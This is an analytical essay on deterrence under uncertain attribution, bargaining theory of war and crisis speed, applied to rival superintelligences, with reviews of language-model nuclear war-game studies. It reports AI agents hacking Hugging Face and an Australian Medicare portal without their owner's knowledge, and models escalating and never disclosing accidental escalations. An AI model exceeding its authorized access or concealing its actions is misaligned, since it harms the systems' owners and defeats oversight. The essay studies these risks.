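Even with a perfectly reliable retaliation system, the victim of an attack has to know whom to strike. In the early 2000s, in an attack later known as Titan Rain, hackers broke into American military networks and took flight-planning software, helicopter specifications and the plans for a NASA Mars orbiter. American leaders usually promise swift retaliation for foreign attacks, but they didn't retaliate for this one. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the attackers. Investigators had traced the break-ins to internet addresses in China, but hackers elsewhere could have been using those addresses.

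### How much punishment uncertain attribution requires

An attacker that expects to gain $G$ and thinks there is a probability $a$ that its victim will identify it and retaliate holds back only if the punishment $P$ satisfies

$$aP > G, \quad \text{or} \quad P > \frac{G}{a}$$

The punishment has to be more than five times the gain if $a$ is 20%, and more than a hundred times the gain if $a$ is 1%. Making the threat harsher works only up to a point, because an agent that cares about resources can't lose more than it has. If it has 100 units and would gain 30 by attacking, even the threat of total destruction deters it only if $a$ is above 30%.

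An agent that might be punished even if it doesn't attack has less reason to refrain from attacking. If its chance of suffering retaliation is 35% when it attacks and 15% when it doesn't, attacking adds only 20 percentage points, so the punishment must be more than five times the gain to deter it. A victim could avoid having to identify the attacker by threatening to punish every suspect, but then any suspect's enemy could get that suspect destroyed by staging an attack.

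### One aggressive rival gives the others cover

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several potential attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of the code, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

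A defender can make three kinds of mistake about a covert attack, and all three have happened. It may miss the attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges for over a year while Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts. A defender may also blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 American investigators first attributed break-ins at the Defense Department to Iraq, but the hackers were three teenagers in California and Israel. Finally, a defender may see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but hackers working for the party's Michigan branch had simulated the attack.

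In the model, the defender gains $y$ by retaliating against the guilty party and loses $1-y$ by retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when the probability that its suspect is guilty exceeds $1-y$. If $y$ is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75% sure.

Take three rivals, A, B and C. When one of them attacks, the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. If $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are how often they attack, Bayes' rule gives the chance that A is guilty when the evidence points to A:

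$$\frac{0.8\,p_A}{0.8\,p_A + 0.1\,p_B + 0.1\,p_C}$$

| Relative frequency of attacks by A, B and C | Chance that A is guilty when the evidence points to A |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 80% |
| 1, 1, 3 | 67% |
| 1.8, 1.8, 3 | 75% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 80% |

If A, B and C attack equally often, evidence pointing to A makes the defender sure enough to retaliate against A. If C starts attacking three times as often, the same evidence leaves the defender only 67% sure, below the 75% it needs to retaliate, because C is now more likely to be the culprit. A and B can then attack without fear of retaliation. But attacking more often makes them more suspect, and once both attack 1.8 times as often as before, the defender is 75% sure again and about to retaliate.

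Baliga and colleagues prove that their full model, which also includes false alarms, always has exactly one equilibrium. If any attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack at least as often as before, and usually more, so a defender can't deter its rivals one at a time. The 2018 American cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia, but in the model, ignoring smaller attackers encourages them to attack, which makes attacks by China and Russia harder to attribute.

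A superintelligence can identify its attacker by elimination if it knows that only one other superintelligence exists and the attack clearly required one. But it can't be sure that nobody else has secretly built or stolen one, and it may not realize that an attack took place at all.

### When better detection backfires

Better detection strengthens deterrence in the model if it reduces false alarms, or if it catches more attacks without making the culprits harder to tell apart. A defender is sometimes better off missing a certain kind of attack if it would always be too unsure of the culprit to retaliate, because detecting such attacks only weakens its evidence against other suspects.

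More information can also weaken deterrence. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees signs of an attack from North Korean servers, which may be a false alarm. It retaliates two-thirds of the time, and North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack. American analysts then learn to recognize a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which appears in a quarter of its attacks. When the snippet is missing, the signs look more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates only a third of the time. North Korea responds by taking a third of its opportunities to attack, up from a quarter.

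In another example, Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but many of the newly detected attacks look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate against Saudi Arabia, so the Saudis attack more. The additional Saudi attacks make Iran less sure of its evidence against Israel too. Iran then retaliates against neither country, and both attack whenever they can.

A defender does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating more often after clear evidence. It may also do best to retaliate less often after ambiguous evidence, because once it deters most attacks, a larger share of ambiguous signals will be false alarms. Baliga and colleagues recommended such a policy to the United States in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019).

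In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon never increases attacks, but giving it a milder one can, because the defender may be tempted to use it when a stronger response would have deterred the attack. This result is a poor guide to two superintelligences with second-strike capabilities, because the model's attackers can't strike back after retaliation. The model also assumes that a defender wants to retaliate once it knows who attacked, which Kavka and others dispute in the nuclear case.

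### Accidents, diseases and hidden flaws

Sabotage can look like an accident because complicated systems often fail on their own. Suppose a country has 20 serious industrial accidents a year, and a rival causes one more that looks just like the rest. Each of the 21 then has about a 5% chance of being sabotage. To be 75% sure that a particular one was sabotage, investigators would need evidence that is 60 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident.

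Disguising attacks as accidents suits an attacker that wants to weaken its rival slowly. Investigators will notice a pattern if there are too many accidents or if they keep affecting the same kind of target. A first strike could not be disguised this way, because it would have to disable nearly all the rival's retaliatory forces at about the same time.

Disease outbreaks can occur naturally, so an attacker could release a disease without anyone being sure there had been an attack. American intelligence agencies have disagreed for years about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. Even when an attack is obvious, finding the culprit can be slow. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist. It took almost seven years to name the man it considers responsible, who had already died. The danger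 to its own people might deter a government from releasing a disease even if nobody could trace the attack, but it wouldn't deter an AI that was indifferent to people.

An attacker can also hide a flaw in something its rival buys. In 2020, hackers put malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. A security firm discovered the code in December, roughly nine months after the first infected updates went out, and the American government formally blamed Russian intelligence in April 2021. A flaw in a computer chip or machine tool could lie unused for much longer. By the time it caused damage, the relevant records might be gone, and investigators might not be able to tell sabotage from an honest mistake.

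### False flags

A false flag is an attack disguised as the work of another party. American officials said Russian military hackers disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. In the model, a forger prefers to imitate a rival that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against such a rival is the most convincing.

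*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that attribution may become harder if many attackers use similar AI tools, or if an AI can attack in someone else's style. A superintelligence with a stolen copy of its rival might not need to imitate the rival's style, because it could have the copy carry out the attack. The evidence would then show the rival's real habits.

The possibility of forged evidence also makes it easier for a guilty attacker to deny responsibility. Suppose A, B and C attack equally often, but C becomes so good at imitating A that half of C's attacks point to A. Evidence against A now leaves the defender 57% sure that A attacked, instead of 80%. A could attack and claim it was framed.

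### Would forensics outrun forgery?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* leaves open whether AI will make attribution easier or harder. AI would help investigators examine enormous amounts of evidence. A forger has to make all of that evidence consistent, including records it doesn't know its victim is keeping. If an attack leaves 20 independent traces and the forger has a 95% chance of faking each one well, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 will stand up to inspection.

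An attacker that only wants to avoid retaliation needs to leave just enough doubt that the victim won't act, even if the attacker remains the main suspect. Framing someone else is harder, because the victim has to be confident enough in the false evidence to retaliate. Superintelligence therefore seems more likely to help attackers escape blame than to help them pin it on a particular rival, though nobody can test this yet.

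The investigators also have more time. In 2018, California police identified a serial killer from DNA he had left at crime scenes decades earlier, before anyone could analyze it. A covert attacker likewise has to worry about methods that its rival hasn't invented yet, at least until technological maturity. A patient superintelligence might take that risk seriously, but only if it expected that its victim could still retaliate years later.

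Much of the best evidence may come from spying on the attacker. Dutch intelligence reportedly broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and watched it attack American targets. A government with such a source may hesitate to reveal it, and other governments would then have to take its accusation on trust. They may be even less willing to accept a superintelligence's conclusion if nobody can follow its reasoning.

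An innocent state could prepare an alibi by publishing a digital fingerprint of its AI's activity logs every day, as a defender could for its list of hidden sites. After an attack, it could open the logs to inspectors to show what the AI had been doing. This wouldn't rule out a secret copy of the AI that kept no logs.

### When the owner doesn't know

Attribution is harder still if the culprit's owner doesn't know what its system did. Two incidents in 2026 show this can happen. Between July 11 and 13, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on July 19 and concluded the next day that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public on July 21.

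The other incident took much longer to come to light. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI's security team reviewed past activity and had recorded the incident by August 12, then emailed the responsible agency on September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The government's systems had also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would examine why.

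If Australia had asked OpenAI about the portal in early July, the company could have sincerely denied involvement and been wrong. Denials are therefore weak evidence, since an owner that doesn't know what its AI did would give the same answer as an innocent one. A government that had ordered an attack could also claim that its AI had acted alone.

One response is to hold owners responsible for whatever their systems do. This would give owners a strong reason to monitor their AI, but it would also make stolen copies more useful for framing them. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed something similar in 2010, holding governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. Baliga and colleagues object that a server's location is weak evidence of who is using it.

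### Retaliating against the wrong party

After the 1998 break-ins, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from, before it learned that teenagers were responsible. A mistake with more powerful weapons could start a war. If retaliating against the right party benefits the victim by 10 units and a mistaken war harms it by 990, the victim should be more than 99% sure before it acts. This standard prevents most mistaken wars, but it also lets a covert attacker escape retaliation by creating a small amount of doubt.

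Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution might sometimes stop a conflict from spreading. A country that suffers mistaken retaliation may not be able to tell who attacked it, so it may not respond. This uncertainty could contain an exchange of cyberattacks, but a country hit by a missile from its rival's territory would probably know whom to blame.

A third party might also provoke a war on purpose, which Cold War strategists called catalytic war. In the earlier example of a bystander with 10% of all resources, a ruinous war between two much larger rivals would leave it with about 96% of what remained. If the bystander values resources linearly and would lose everything by failing, it would gain on average from trying to provoke the war if it had more than about a 10% chance of success.

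The two large rivals can also recognize that a third party might profit from a war between them, so each should be suspicious of evidence that would push it into one. They could agree in advance to share records after an attack and let each other's investigators examine the damage. An automatic trigger for retaliation would leave no time for this. Investigating before retaliating is much safer for a rival with a secure second strike.

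## Whether better reasoning would prevent war

Two rivals that could always identify an attacker might still go to war over resources, territory or influence. But war destroys part of what they are fighting over, so there should be some way of sharing it that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such a deal. His explanations apply even to leaders who reason well, so better reasoning alone might not keep superintelligences from going to war.

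### A settlement both sides prefer

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war for it, and the war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 50 to A on average (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). A prefers to settle if it gets more than 50, and B prefers to settle if it gets more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both sides would therefore rather accept any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 than fight.

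The range of possible settlements is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from a war. If both sides have a secure second strike and each would lose 40 in a war, the range is 80 wide, from 20 to 100. Deterrence makes an acceptable settlement easier to find, but it also gives them more to argue about.

Agents that like risk are harder to satisfy by dividing the prize. Suppose war would destroy 20 of the prize's 100 units, the winner would take the other 80, and both sides have the convex utility function described earlier ($x^2$). A would want at least 62 to give up its chance of victory and B would want at least 51, which is more than the prize can provide. They could still avoid war by drawing lots for the whole prize at the same 60–40 odds, because the winner would get 100 instead of 80.

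Fearon gave three reasons why rational rivals might fight: they may hide how strong they are, be unable to trust each other's promises, or want something they can't divide. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on this list and asks whether AGIs could overcome each problem.

### Hidden strength

Now suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. A's chance of victory is 40% if B is strong and 80% if B is weak, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A strong B will concede up to 50, and a weak B up to 90.

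If A asks for 50, it gets 50 either way. If it asks for 90, a weak B agrees but a strong B fights, and fighting a strong B is worth only 30 to A. Asking for 90 is still worth 60 on average, so A does it, and there is a 50% chance of war. A would ask for 50 only if it were more than 67% sure that B was strong.

Announcing strength, like announcing a hidden reserve, proves little. If B could prove its strength, A would ask a strong B for 50 and a weak B for 90, and there would be no need to fight.

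Superintelligences might be able to provide this proof. Clifton suggests that AGIs could make copies of themselves for each other to inspect. But B may not want to reveal everything, for example if its strength depends on a secret weapon that A could counter once it knew. In that case, the copies could inspect each other in isolation and report only what the two sides need to reach a deal. Alternatively, A could first commit not to exploit what it learns. B would then reveal its strength, and they would settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war. According to Clifton, agents that can make such conditional deals always have an efficient outcome available.

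But a copy can only report the information it has. A government could give its AI false records of the country's arsenal before letting a rival inspect a copy, and the copy would sincerely repeat them.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AIs of roughly human-level power would be especially likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war against each other. Nobody has fought such a war, benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and humans and AIs may interpret the same evidence differently. Two superintelligences built by similar methods would probably interpret evidence more similarly, but they would also have no earlier war of their kind to learn from.

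Two rival superintelligences can avoid war if they agree on each side's chance of winning, even if they are wrong. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both wrongly believe that A has an 80% chance of victory, they can still settle by giving A between 70 and 90. No settlement is possible if they are so optimistic that their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120%.

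### Promises and a jointly built successor

A settlement also has to last, and Goldstein argues that AI makes this harder because its capabilities can grow quickly, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI systems may improve themselves. A side that expects its rival to outgrow it may doubt that the rival will keep to today's terms, and may prefer to attack before the rival pulls ahead. Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, during which the two sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain.

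Sometimes the settlement causes the shift in power. Suppose A's share would include a chip factory that raises its chance of victory from 60% to 80%. Once A has the factory, it can reopen the dispute and credibly threaten war unless it gets at least 70. B can foresee this and may refuse to hand over the factory. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs would face the same difficulty over whether an AI may improve itself, because any compromise that allows a little self-improvement also allows a small shift in power.

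Clifton argues that two AGIs, A and B, could build a successor whose goal is to act according to their treaty. This arrangement is sometimes called a value handshake. They would design the successor together, and each would check the design. If they had agreed on a 60–40 split, the successor would use their combined resources to serve A's goals and B's goals in that proportion. Because it would control both sides' forces, neither side could later grow strong enough to demand better terms.

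If A handed its forces to the shared successor first, B could keep its own and attack. Two equal rivals could instead each hand over 1% of their original forces at a time, so that neither was ever more than one step behind. If B stopped after 60 steps, the successor would already control three times the forces B had left. But gradual handover works only for forces that both sides can count, and each would worry that the other had kept a hidden reserve.

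The two AIs would also have to confirm that their successor was running the program they had designed, which is as hard as verifying an automatic retaliation system. If governments commanded the AIs, those governments would have to give up control of their own forces, which few would agree to.

### Prizes that can't be divided

Some things lose their value when the two sides split them. Clifton gives the example of a holy site that two countries claim. One country could buy out the other, or they could draw lots. They wouldn't need a referee. Each could seal a random number in an envelope, and after they opened both, one country would get the site if the sum was even and the other if it was odd.

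But the country that loses the draw can still decide to fight, since its chance of winning a war is the same as before. The draw prevents war only if both sides can commit to accepting the result. A jointly built successor could enforce the result, so superintelligences that had found a way to make binding promises would mostly have solved this problem too. The hardest case would be a draw to decide which of two AIs continues to exist, because breaking its word could not leave the loser any worse off.

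### Why capable rivals might still fight

Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight despite these possibilities. First, an AGI might take so long to make itself transparent that its rival got ahead. Second, AIs might become able to start a destructive war before they could inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Third, a civilization's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computation. Better technology would gradually reduce the first two problems, if the rivals survived long enough to develop it, but the limit on computation might never go away.

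Even if two AIs disclosed everything to each other, they could still lock in incompatible demands in a commitment race. Clifton also warns that partial progress could backfire, since an AI that learns to make its threats more believable may commit to carrying them out more often.

The case for settlement assumes that each side cares only about its own share. Suppose each side in the original example also counts a loss of 1 to its rival as a gain of 0.5 to itself. The range of settlements both prefer to war then shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each values the other's losses as highly as its own gains, the range shrinks to a single point, 60, which is no better for either side than war. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but points out that training could encourage milder forms. If developers select the AIs that do best relative to their opponents, an AI can improve its ranking by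 harming the others.

### Keeping a war limited

Two enemies can also gain by limiting a war they have failed to prevent. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks its enemy is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies have often relied on what Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognize. Examples include a coastline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would share enough of them, because an AI might have no cities, civilians or territory. Two superintelligences would have more in common and might find shared limits more easily. But those limits might not protect people, since the two could agree to spare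 each other's backups and still bomb cities.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Suppose a disputed region is worth 30 to A and 15 to B, and each would lose 200 in a war. B won't believe that A would deliberately start a war over the region. Schelling's solution was a threat that leaves something to chance. A takes a step, such as sending warships close to B's, that creates some risk of a war neither side has chosen. If the risk is 10%, each side loses 20 on average by standing firm. That is less than the region is worth to A but more than it is worth to B, so B gives way.

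In this example, A will accept up to a 15% chance of war and B only 7.5%. They might take turns raising the risk until one gives up.

In human crises, the risk of unintended war comes from accidents, misread orders and frightened people. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. Its captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Neither government had planned that risk, but both knew such incidents could happen.

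If superintelligence A had perfect control over its forces, it couldn't make the same kind of threat against its rival B, because B would know that A would launch only by choice and had no reason to. A would have to add the randomness deliberately, for example with a machine that has a 1% chance of launching every hour until B gives way. The total risk would be about 10% after ten hours. A would also have to make itself unable to cancel a launch once the machine triggered it, so the machine is a commitment device like those for automatic retaliation. Its advantage is that A has to commit only to a small risk of war.

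If both sides know how much the region is worth to each, they can work out in advance that B will give up first, so B should give way before the machine starts. If B doesn't know how much the region is worth to A, it may hold out for a few hours to see whether A is serious, which creates a real risk of war. Randomness makes the threat easier to believe, but the danger still depends on hidden information.

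Perfect control is probably unrealistic. Hardware fails, and two complicated systems may react to each other in ways neither predicted. A state-commanded superintelligence would also have to deal with human officers and politicians, who could add considerable unpredictability.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

The simulated nuclear crises mentioned earlier, in which nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down, also included accidents of this kind (Payne, 2026, *Shall we play a game?*). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

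Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities, and each had a score that the models couldn't see. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, a threat against major cities scored 850, and full nuclear war scored 1,000.

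Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table gives the share in which it reached each level:

| Model | Nuclear signaling (125+) | Tactical use (450+) | Threats against cities (850+) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

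King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% figure for nuclear threats but quotes Payne using it for tactical nuclear use. Both are correct, because both sides signaled with nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games and at least one side reached the tactical level in 20. The university also says that crossing the tactical threshold was less common than making threats, which is true if each side in each game is counted separately. Of those 42 cases, 32 reached the tactical level and 41 reached nuclear signaling.

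The tactical figure may slightly overstate actual use because it includes every action that scored 450 or more. That includes threats against cities, which score 850 even if nobody has fired a nuclear weapon.

Specific warnings worked about as badly as nuclear escalation in general. The players made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and their opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, such as ceasing military activity and proposing a ceasefire. The most accommodating choice anyone made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 7% of actions.

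Every nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and at least one accident happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the player responsible knew the escalation was accidental. No player ever told its opponent, and opponents tended to treat accidents as deliberate. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. A critique on LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the published totals mix accidents with the models' own decisions.

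GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in one of six games and lost all four games against other models. With deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, players were warned that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, whoever was ahead at the end got the entire prize.

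The rules made peaceful settlement unattractive. The side that chose the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and the players could not inspect each other or sign a binding treaty. Some of the stories also included an indivisible prize or a strong reason to strike first, which are among the conditions that make war rational in Fearon's theory. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether better reasoners would reach a settlement if the rules allowed one.

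The games show that a model can recognize a danger without acting to avoid it. Claude once described the crisis as an extremely dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply. GPT-5.2's results also suggest that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another. But 21 games are too few for precise estimates, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. The models may also have been imitating the Cold War strategists in their training data, which a superintelligence with its own goals might not do.

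### Looking for a replication

Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's experiment exactly, and related studies have produced mixed results. An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024), found that all five models tested showed some escalation but rarely used nuclear weapons.

Leo Keay's simulations, described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, use more realistic scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Across hundreds of runs, sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a conventional campaign. This use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Keay gives no figures, so the results are hard to compare with Payne's.

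*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend actions in 76 escalation scenarios. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. No model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. But each scenario was a single question, so the models never had to respond to an opponent's escalation.

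Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A single run of a war game may therefore reveal little about how a model usually behaves. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no war game involving language models should inform military planning or policy without an auditable case that using it is safe. Matlin would use open-ended games to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

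*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports the result that bears most directly on Fearon's puzzle. AI players controlled two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

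An order like that leaves little room for compromise, so the result fits Fearon's theory. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the difference from Payne's results may come from the format as well as the goals.

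## Decisions at machine speed

Two rivals with nothing to fight over can still go to war if each fears a surprise attack. Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether this could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament. His example was a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

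### When fear is enough

Let peace cost a side nothing, striking first cost it $a$, and being struck first cost it $b$. If the side thinks there is a probability $p$ that an attack is imminent, waiting costs it $pb$ on average. It strikes when

$$pb > a, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{a}{b}$$

If striking first means a loss of 20 and being struck first means a loss of 100, a 20% chance of attack is enough to justify striking first. If retaliation raises the loss from striking first to 95, the side has to be more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. Unlike the earlier threshold formula, this one includes no prize, so it describes a war that neither side wants.

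Each side's fear also increases the other's. Suppose A and B each start by putting the chance that the other will attack at 12%. Because a frightened rival is more likely to strike, each adds to that 12% half a percentage point for every point in the other's current estimate. Their estimates rise from 12% to 18%, then to 21%, and eventually approach 24%. Neither would have attacked at 12%, but both pass the 20% threshold in the third round. In general, an initial estimate $f$ grows to $f/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the number of points each side adds for every point in the other's estimate. If $m$ is 0.8, 12% grows to 60%. Economists use the same formula to describe how spending spreads through an economy.

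If both sides can retaliate, $m$ is small, because a rival that needs 95% certainty is unlikely to attack out of fear. With $m$ at 0.1, a fear of 12% grows to only about 13%.

Human governments might go through these rounds over several days, with time for reassurance in between. Two superintelligences could calculate the end point immediately. That would leave no time for anyone to talk the two sides out of the trap, although speed doesn't create it.

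### Thinking, weapons and messages

A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human staff can fit three weeks of deliberation into a missile's 30-minute flight, or two days into a three-minute flight. Thinking faster doesn't help if an attack gives no warning.

The speed of communication determines whether the victim can ask what is happening. On Earth, a message through optical fiber can reach the other side of the planet and return in about 0.2 seconds. In space, a defender that sees a weapon launched at speed $v$ has time for

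$$n = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{v}-1\right)$$

questions and answers before it arrives, where $c$ is the speed of light. The distance cancels out, because a rival twice as far away takes twice as long to hit and twice as long to answer. A weapon slower than a third of the speed of light leaves time for at least one exchange, and a faster one leaves time for none.

| Attack | Longest possible warning | Deliberation at 1,000 times human speed | Questions and answers possible |
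|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that spreads in one second | 1 second | 17 minutes | 5 |
| Missile across the Earth | 30 minutes | 3 weeks | 9,000 |
| Spacecraft at 30 km/s from ten light-minutes away | 69 days | 190 years | 5,000 |
| Projectile at 90% of light speed from ten light-minutes away | 67 seconds | 19 hours | None |

Faster thinking probably leaves more time to decide how to respond to a missile attack, since no planner can shorten a ballistic flight by much. An autonomous superintelligence benefits more than a president, who still reads and talks at human speed. But if an AI finishes in a second an analysis that used to take ten minutes, the president gains nearly ten minutes. Horowitz makes this argument for faster detection of launches.

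A cyberattack would probably move faster than the defender can decide what to do, because the damage may be complete before the defender notices anything. The defender therefore has to think either before the attack, while it searches for intruders, or after it, when it decides how to respond.

For rivals light-minutes apart, the result depends on the weapon. A defender facing the fast projectile would have time for 19 hours' worth of thought but no way to ask whether the launch was an accident. Each rival could station a copy of itself near the other as an ambassador. The copy could answer at once, but its news from home would be ten minutes old, and its hosts might tamper with it.

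However fast a superintelligence thinks, it still has to wait for the next radar reading.

### How algorithms could escalate

Suppose two rivals each use an automated system that follows a rule to stay one alert level above the other, on a scale of ten. The rule looks cautious to each side, but together the systems escalate. A goes to level 1, B to level 2, A to level 3, and so on. If officials take an hour over each step, the two sides reach level 10 after ten hours, and someone will probably have called the other side by then. If each step takes a tenth of a second, they reach it in one second.

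Something like this happened in the American stock market on May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to a joint report by two market regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Economists still dispute how much of the crash the selling program caused.

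The 2010 flash crash illustrates how a loop can form without anyone designing it, but a loop between rival powers would be harder to stop and its effects harder to undo. The exchange could halt all trading at once, and the authorities later cancelled thousands of the worst trades. Rival powers have no authority above them that could halt both sides, and the damage from an explosion can't be reversed. Pausing is also more dangerous for them, since a trader who pauses usually loses little, while a power that pauses may lose a vulnerable missile force. A launcher takes minutes to leave its garrison, much longer than prices take to move, so a spiral at market speed is most plausible for cyberattacks and alert orders. Superintelligences could probably recognize such a loop, which the trading programs of 2010 couldn't, but they might still escalate if each feared striking second.

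Speed may also push governments to give up control before a crisis begins. Horowitz describes how a state might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would never get to make a reasoned nuclear decision. It could respond by planning to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead lands, or by giving commanders advance permission to launch. People under time pressure tend to rely on quick intuition. GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in Payne's timed war games, which suggests that deadlines can affect machines too.

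A warning algorithm has few real nuclear attacks to learn from, so its developers have to train it on simulated ones. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A superintelligence might generalize much better than today's systems, but it would have no more real attacks to study.

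### How speed could calm a crisis

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket rising off the coast of Norway that looked like an American submarine missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. An AI that could search every official message in a second would probably have found the notice, and it could also have asked Norway about the rocket.

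Better warning systems would raise fewer false alarms, but leaders would have more reason to believe each one. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any given hour of a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and the warning system detects nearly every attack.

| Chance of a false alarm in an hour | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

A side with a threshold of 20% would strike after an alarm from any of these systems, so it becomes less likely to start a war by mistake as false alarms become rarer. A side with a threshold of 95% would wait after an alarm from either of the two worse systems but might act on one from the best, which would make it slightly more likely to start a war by mistake.

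The designers also have to balance the risk of missing an attack against the risk of a false alarm. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of a warning system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or raise the alarm over a real seagull. More money can reduce both errors, but with a fixed budget, guarding against one generally makes the other more likely.

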